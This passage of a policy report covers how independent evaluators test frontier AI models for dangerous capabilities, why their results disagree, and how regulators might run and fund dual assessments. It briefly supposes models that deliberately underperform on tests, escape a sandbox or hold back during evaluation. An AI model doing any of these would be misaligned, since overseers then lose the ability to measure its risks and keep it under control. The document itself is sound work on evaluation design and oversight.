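In 2025, evaluators disagreed about OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

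| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's version: choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| SecureBio's version: identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's results suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at this dangerous skill, while SecureBio's suggested a meaningful improvement. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached the point where a better model could no longer score higher. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

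Here the evaluator with the lower scores had the more informative test. A higher score can be taken as a sign of better elicitation only when the tasks are equally hard, and a requirement to find every correct answer is much harder to meet. Anyone who preferred OpenAI's 59% because it was higher would have missed the improvement.

OpenAI's and Irregular's different results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret because several conditions differed. To find out why Irregular saw less, one could give its team OpenAI's target and scaffold, then change one of them at a time.

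### The two scores for o3 in mathematics

An older dispute over o3 shows how several causes of disagreement can combine. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

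Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. Epoch said OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If o3 solved 25% of the 180 and 10% of the 290, the difference is about four standard errors.

The different problem sets probably can't explain the whole gap either. A model that scores 25% on 180 problems has solved 45 of them. If the larger set contained all 180, solving the same 45 and none of the new problems would give a score of about 16%, not 10%.

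Leaked answers were a legitimate concern. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to their statements and solutions, apart from a holdout of 50. If o3 had learned the answers, it should have done worse on the holdout than on the rest. But the holdout is so small that comparing the scores would reveal only a large difference.

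In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. These errors may have lowered both scores, but they could have caused the gap only if they were much more common in the problems Epoch used.

The most convincing explanation is that OpenAI and Epoch tested different models with different amounts of computing power. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, had tested an early version called o3-preview with nearly the maximum computing power available. BusinessGhana reports that ARC Prize later said the public o3 was a different model, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests. OpenAI's December results had also included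 a lower score that matched Epoch's.

Both scores may therefore have been roughly right. If the test had measured a dangerous capability, Epoch's 10% would have been the better guide to what the public could do with o3, while OpenAI's 25% would have better indicated what its own staff could do with a stronger version.

### Why two studies of novices in biology disagree

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI models help novices with biology that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) found that the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the main laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found that novices with models did far better on computer-based tasks than novices without them.

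| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and design problems on a computer, for up to 13 hours |
| Main measure | Completing a sequence of three core tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks |
| With the internet only | 6.6% | about 5% |
| With AI models as well | 5.2% | over 17% |

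The difference between the studies probably isn't just chance. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of success rates is about 3.4, which is above the laboratory trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62).

The models don't explain much of the disagreement either. Both groups of participants used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and versions of Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, but about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. Stricter safeguards would also have reduced the benefit in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, yet that study found the larger benefit.

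The studies mostly differ in what they measured. A novice can correctly answer a question about cell culture and still contaminate the cells. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. Both results can be correct, so the computer-based result doesn't show that the laboratory trial failed.

Participants in both studies may still have elicited the models' capabilities poorly. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had their help. For example, on one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%.

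Whether this counts as an elicitation failure depends on the threat. If the concern is an untrained person working alone, clumsy prompting is part of what the study should measure. If the concern is someone who has practised with AI tools, both studies probably understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The laboratory trial is also weaker evidence of safety than "no significant difference" might suggest. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible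 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for results like this. Researchers decide in advance how much help would be dangerous, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. The paper's example of such a limit is a fivefold increase in performance. The laboratory results rule out a fivefold increase for these participants and models, but not a twofold one.

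Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing people alone, models alone and people with models on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this for most of their tasks, so they could see that novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Without results for models alone, an evaluator can't easily tell a weak model from a user who asked it the wrong things.

### What evaluators have to report

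These comparisons all require the evaluators to publish more than a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. Many of its 28 criteria would help explain a disagreement. In its playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks for further details that matter when models work on long tasks.

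| Possible cause of a gap | What both evaluators should report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Number of tasks and runs, and the uncertainty of the score | STREAM |
| Different models or safeguards | Exact version tested and which safeguards were active | STREAM |
| Different tasks | Question format, scoring method and an example | STREAM |
| Different human baselines | Who the people were, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's | STREAM |
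| Grading errors | Who or what graded the answers, and whether automated grades matched human ones | STREAM |
| Weak elicitation | Methods used, and results under other conditions | STREAM |
| Different budgets | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | OpenAI |
| Cheating or leaked answers | How evaluators checked, and how the score changed | OpenAI |

OpenAI also asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing. To compare several models fairly, an evaluator might use one standard scaffold for all of them. To find out how dangerous one model could be, they should use the strongest scaffold available. The two scores are expected to differ, and that difference shouldn't be treated as a dispute.

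Developers have often left out such details. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, checked reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on three leading models from spring 2025. None fully described its elicitation methods, gave an example question from a benchmark, or stated what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, although practice may have improved since.

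McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test itself. An evaluator could disclose a tiny token budget in full and still miss a capability because of it, but a second evaluator would at least know from the report what to change.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

Suppose the model completed 34 of evaluator A's 100 tasks and 36 of evaluator B's 100. With separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 11 points in A's favour to 15 in B's. Even with scores this close, the evaluators would need more tasks or a paired comparison to show that their setups are about equally good.

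Even precise agreement doesn't show that elicitation succeeded. AISI describes a model that might succeed at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Two evaluators who stopped at 2 million would agree on 5%, and both would underestimate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could achieve. They would also agree if the model deliberately underperformed on both tests.

The evaluators can look for signs that they stopped too early. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed in its simulated network attacks. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may reflect a time limit or a poor scaffold rather than the limit of the model's ability.

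Running a model more times with the same tools may not reveal what it could do with better ones. When Epoch AI pooled results from many runs on FrontierMath, 32 runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other system solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent had solved 14. ChatGPT Agent was a different system, but it was also the only one with a web search tool, which Epoch considers the likely reason. Two evaluators who had each run GPT-5 without web search would probably have agreed closely, and neither would have learned that those 14 problems could be solved.

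## How to set up an assessment with two evaluators

Before hiring a second evaluator, a regulator should work out what the first could do with the same money. Suppose one evaluator finds a danger 60% of the time on one unit of budget and 72% of the time on two. Its miss rate is then 40% on one unit and 28% on two. If two evaluators get one unit each, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is:

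0.4² + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

This is below 28% only if ρ is below 0.5. The break-even point depends on how much the first evaluator would gain from a second unit:

| One evaluator's detection rate on two units | Two evaluators do better if ρ is below |
|---|---|
| 66% | 0.75 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.17 |

AISI's gains from larger token budgets suggest that an evaluator with little compute could be in the last row. It makes sense to fund the first evaluator until more budget stops helping much, and only then to add another. A second evaluator also duplicates set-up work, because both have to learn the system and build a scaffold. If this duplication cut each one's detection rate from 60% to 55%, the break-even ρ in the middle row would fall to about 0.31.

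Nobody has measured ρ between AI evaluation teams. The rough estimates for Dutch radiologists ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, and the averages for AI graders were about 0.4 to 0.6. These values are close enough to the break-even points that a second evaluator who works much like the first could easily be a poor use of the money.

Comparing a second evaluator with a doubled budget for the first assumes that the first evaluator wants to find dangerous capabilities. If it would rather please the developer, the larger budget won't help much, and a second evaluator is also useful as a check on the first.

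### Which dangers justify the cost

If a second assessment costs $1 million and the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the assessment's value depends on how often it catches a danger that the first one missed. When each evaluator misses 40% of dangerous models and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the second evaluator catches a further 12% of dangerous models, which is 2.4% of all assessments. If developers act on half of those findings, the second evaluator prevents harm in 1.2% of assessments. Leaving aside the cost of extra false alarms, it pays for itself if the average harm prevented is above about $83 million. For a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous, that figure rises to about $1.7 billion.

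Duplicating an assessment is easiest to justify when a model is close to a threshold and a miss could be catastrophic or irreversible. For example, a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near or past one may also benefit from tests with different methods.

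A regulator would save little money by calling in the second evaluator only if the first finds nothing. In 1,000 assessments with 200 dangerous models and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first evaluator would report danger in 160 cases, so 840 would still need a second assessment. Waiting for the first result would also roughly double the testing time.

### How much to duplicate

Suppose a model needs tests for four dangers, and each test takes the same amount of work. If both evaluators run every test, they run eight in total. If they duplicate only the test for the danger closest to its threshold and divide the other three between them, they run five.

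Having both evaluators run a core set of tests and splitting the rest between them costs less than having both run everything, and it uses fewer scarce experts. The shared tests also show how often the evaluators agree, which gives some idea of how far to trust the results that come from only one of them. But each evaluator might put its best people on the shared tests, knowing those results will be compared, and neglect the rest. A regulator can discourage this by re-checking a random sample of the other tests without warning.

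### Similar or different methods

If both evaluators use the same tests, a disagreement is fairly easy to explain. But different methods are more likely to keep ρ below the break-even point, and they make agreement stronger evidence.

The drawback is that evaluators with nothing in common can't easily tell why their results differ. A reasonable compromise is to give both the same core tasks, let each use its own scaffold and grader, and have each add tasks of its own.

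The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving people who test safeguards a list of known vulnerabilities, to avoid redundant work. But some redundancy is desirable when the aim is a second opinion, so the evaluators should get the list only after they have submitted their own findings.

### Equal access

For the core of the assessment, both evaluators need the same model version, safeguards and amount of time. Unequal access could already be a problem. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It would be hard to compare METR's results with those of a second evaluator who could only send prompts to the same model.

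Unequal access has some advantages. One evaluator could examine the model's internal activity while the other attacks it from outside, as a real criminal would, and fewer people would hold sensitive information. But this is closer to dividing the work than repeating it, so it suits the parts of the assessment outside the core.

For dangers that can arise inside the company, both evaluators need to start testing before the final version of the model exists, and then repeat their most important tests on that version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

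### Who selects and pays the evaluators

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, and some proposed laws would let them continue to do so. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. Under this bill and California's SB 813, which failed this session, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

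*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares company-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Some evidence on this comes from Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

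Even if two evaluators are required, a developer that picks both can choose weak ones. Suppose five evaluators miss 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of dangers, and their errors are independent. If the developer chose the two weakest, the pair would miss 30% of dangers, compared with an average of 15.5% for a randomly drawn pair.

The argument for letting developers choose their evaluators is that they know which ones have the right skills and can be trusted with their secrets. A regulator could keep much of that benefit by letting the developer choose one evaluator from an approved list and picking the other at random.

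Payment is only one source of pressure on evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for not covering pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report in the hope of being invited back, which a disclosure form can't reveal.

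Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A bill in the New York State Legislature would let regulators impose such a period on verifiers' staff and revoke a verifier's accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants funding to continue after an unflattering report.

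### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the existing system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around two cities to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

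The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was usually too little to cover proper measurements.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits, typically 10 days after the auditor's.
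- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories under the old system near the end, to measure how honest the auditors there had been. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

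The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result. The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

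The researchers introduced the first three of the four parts together, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

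The Gujarat experiment shows that the same auditors can behave very differently when someone else selects, pays and checks them. This probably applies to AI evaluators who have a reason to please developers, but it is less relevant to honest mistakes. The Gujarat auditors could have measured the pollution with standard equipment and often seem not to have tried, whereas an AI evaluator can try hard and still fail to elicit a capability.

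Random assignment is also harder with few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a regulator might find only three or four organisations able to assess a model's skill at virology. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may be better where an examiner needs time to learn a client's affairs, as evaluators of AI developers do.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would need the most change for AI assessments. A second pollution reading is a good measure of the truth, but a second AI assessment can miss the same danger as the first. Paying evaluators to match each other would also reward copying. It would be safer to cut an evaluator's pay when a re-check finds a real capability the evaluator missed, or shows that a danger it reported wasn't real.

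Re-checking a random 20% of assessments requires an average of 1.2 units per assessment, compared with 2 for full duplication. The next table shows how many dangers would go undetected under each arrangement, with ρ = 0.5. The last column assumes that the prospect of a check makes every evaluator more careful, so that each misses 30% of dangers instead of 40%.

| Arrangement | Cost | Missed if evaluators don't change | Missed if checks make them more careful |
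|---|---|---|---|
| No second evaluator | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Random 20% re-checked | 1.2 | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| Everything duplicated | 2 | 28% | 19.5% |

Random re-checks are well worth the extra work if many misses come from low effort, but nearly useless if they come from hard problems. They also leave 80% of assessments with only one evaluator, which is hard to accept when a single miss could be catastrophic. A sensible approach is to duplicate every assessment near a threshold and re-check a random sample of the others.

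### Liability for each evaluator's own findings

Each evaluator should sign its own report and answer for it alone, to avoid the free-riding that shared liability can encourage in joint audits.

But heavy liability for every miss would encourage evaluators to report danger whenever they were unsure, and small nonprofits might stop doing the work. Limiting liability to failing to run the agreed tests or hiding a result would avoid most of these problems. Evaluators also need protection from developers, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits.

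Penalties do little unless somebody checks. Gujarat could already strip auditors of their certification for false reports, and they still filed a great many.

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers have money at stake in the risk assessment. Insurers would then have good reason to pay for a strict second evaluator. Insurance works less well for the worst catastrophes, because the losses could exceed what any insurer can pay.

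### The sequence

1. **Fixed plans.** The regulator sets the threat, the threshold and the core tasks. Each evaluator then files a plan with its methods, budget and scoring rules before it gets the model. An arbitrator reads both plans for obvious flaws without showing either to the other evaluator.
2. **Sealed reports.** The evaluators work without contact and submit their reports and transcripts by the same deadline. Neither sees the other's findings or the developer's conclusions before then, for the reasons that the Dutch mammogram trial gave.
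3. **Exchange of findings.** Both get the other's report at the same time. They may change their verdicts, but the original reports stay on file, and each change needs a stated reason.
4. **Swapped methods.** If they disagree, they audit the higher result and run their own tasks with each other's scaffolds, following the steps for diagnosing a gap.
5. **Arbitration.** The arbitrator decides which findings are valid and whether they meet the threshold. The evaluators don't have to agree with the decision or with each other.
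6. **Publication.** Both reports come out with the arbitrator's decision and any remaining dissent.

The regulator should set the scope because one that is too narrow can make an assessment pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, a law that appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

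A fixed plan shouldn't stop evaluators from following up unexpected results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge. An evaluator can record each change, so that readers know which tests it planned and which it added after seeing some results. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. It is safest for companies to do this after the evaluators have submitted their sealed reports, with every correction kept on file.

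The sealing needs one exception. An evaluator who finds an immediate danger, such as a model that has escaped its sandbox, should warn the developer and the regulator at once.

### Which finding to act on while the evaluators disagree

The developer should act as if the higher capability finding is correct until someone shows that it is invalid. One evaluator's valid success outweighs the other's failure, and the developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later but can't undo a catastrophe.

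The obvious objection is that this gives each evaluator a temporary veto. One careless or overcautious evaluator could hold up a safe model.

How serious that is depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the assessment. If that chance was 20%, and each evaluator has a 30% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a disagreement raises it to about 53%, and acting on the higher finding is clearly right. If the chance was only 1%, a disagreement raises it to about 4%, and acting on the higher finding makes sense only if a miss is more than about 22 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is surely true for a weapon of mass destruction, but it may not be for a modest gain in some routine hacking skill.

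The rule should also account for noise in the scores. If two evaluators' scores each have a standard error of 5 points, the higher one will overstate the model's ability by about 3 points on average, even if both evaluators are equally good. A score that barely crosses a threshold therefore needs a rerun before it counts as strong evidence, while a working exploit does not.

To limit the damage from false alarms, the evaluator with the higher finding should hand over its evidence on the first day, the arbitrator should work to a deadline, and the provisional safeguards should be ones the developer can easily reverse, such as restricting advanced cyber work to approved users. If the developer causes a delay, for example by withholding transcripts, the safeguards should stay in place until it cooperates.

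Current US proposals differ on who could enforce such a rule. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which supports licensed verifiers, compares three of these proposals. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter a deployment after a bad assessment, while OpenAI's would give the government a more advisory role.

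### An imagined cyber assessment

Suppose a developer wants to release a model whose predecessor came close to a cyber threshold. The model crosses the threshold if it breaks into at least three of ten well-protected servers without human help. Under the plan, a valid success by either evaluator counts.

The regulator draws evaluators A and B from a list of five and pays each a fixed fee. Both get 20 business days and the same version of the model without safety training. They also get five attempts per server, with 50 million tokens for each attempt. Each evaluator uses its own scaffold.

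In the sealed reports submitted at the deadline, A lists one success, on server 2, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. B lists four successes, on servers 2, 5, 7 and 9, and concludes that the model is above the threshold. The developer provisionally limits cyber work to approved users.

B hands over its exploits and transcripts. A's staff notice that the model found a published exploit through web search on server 9, so its success there doesn't count. The three remaining successes are still enough.

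The evaluators then swap scaffolds. A's team breaks into servers 2, 5 and 8 with B's scaffold, while B's team breaks into only server 2 with A's. A's scaffold had been deleting old error messages to save space, and the model kept repeating the same mistakes, so A's first result was an elicitation failure. The swap also produces a success that neither evaluator had before.

The arbitrator reruns the exploits for servers 2, 5, 7 and 8 on clean machines, and all four work. But server 7 lacks a protection that the official release has, so the arbitrator excludes it.

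| Stage | Servers with a valid success so far | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reports | 2, 5, 7, 9 | 4 |
| Audit of B's transcripts | 2, 5, 7 | 3 |
| Swapped scaffolds | 2, 5, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Arbitration | 2, 5, 8 | 3 |

The model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards stay in place. Evaluator A accepts the three exploits but publishes a dissent, arguing that the test provides little evidence about servers with active defenders. Readers can weigh that argument, which would not have appeared in a joint report.

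With only evaluator A, the developer would have released the model without the safeguards. A careful reviewer who had only B's results would have excluded servers 7 and 9, leaving the model below the threshold. If all of B's successes had been invalid, the developer could have lifted its restrictions after perhaps three weeks.

### How failures would become visible

A regulator that keeps the sealed reports, logs and final verdicts can look for four ways in which the arrangement might fail:

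| Failure | What would show it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Sealed reports almost never disagree | Shared methods also produce agreement |
| Low effort | Few attempts in the logs, and missed test cases | An evaluator can run many useless attempts |
| Lenient evaluators | Scores cluster just below thresholds, and evaluators that developers choose find less than those drawn at random | A few assessments a year give little data |
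| Forced consensus | Sealed disagreements vanish from the final reports without a stated cause | Pressure may start before the reports are sealed |

Some disagreement is normal. With the error rates used above and ρ = 0.5, two evaluators would disagree in about 8% of assessments. The chance of no disagreement in 50 assessments is less than 2%, so 50 agreements in a row would be a reason to investigate.

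The regulator can test an evaluator's effort most easily with a model that has a hidden ability the regulator already knows about. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical work on similar contracts, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Suppose a diligent evaluator finds 70% of such abilities and a lazy one finds 40%. If the regulator investigates anyone who finds four or fewer out of ten, it will catch about 63% of lazy evaluators and wrongly suspect about 5% of diligent ones. A score that low on ten tests therefore justifies further investigation but not a penalty.

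Choosing lenient evaluators could produce a pattern like the one in Gujarat, where pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. But with only a few dozen AI assessments a year, a regulator might need several years to detect it.

### The security risk of a second evaluator

If each evaluator with deep access has a 1% chance of a serious leak during an assessment, adding a second raises the risk from 1% to almost 2%. In the earlier cost example, the second evaluator prevented harm in 1.2% of assessments. If a leak were as harmful as releasing a dangerous model unguarded, the extra risk would cancel most of that benefit. A leak is probably less harmful if the evaluator only has an account that the developer can close, and could be worse if the evaluator has a copy of the model.

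GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that assessors who work inside the developer's company can have deeper access under stronger security controls. OpenAI has included a secure on-site environment in its protocols for embedded assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

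However, on-site work makes independence harder to protect. Two teams in the same building may talk, and a developer that runs their computers could see their results before the deadline. The teams would need separate rooms and accounts. Records of their work should go to the regulator, and the developer should see only what it needs to detect a security breach.

Exchanging findings creates a risk, because a working exploit endangers anyone whose software has the flaw. The evaluators and the arbitrator can examine exploits inside the secure environment without taking copies. They should tell the software's maintainers about the flaws and keep the technical details out of the published reports until a fix is available. The AI Evaluator Forum wants any redaction process to be time-limited and restricted to specific interests such as security and privacy, which would make it harder for a developer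 to use security to justify hiding an embarrassing result.

The second evaluator also doesn't need every kind of access. In the imagined cyber assessment, an account with an unrestricted model was enough to expose A's weak scaffold, and neither evaluator needed the model's weights or training data. Access to the model's internal activity would be worth the added risk mainly if there were signs that the model was holding back.
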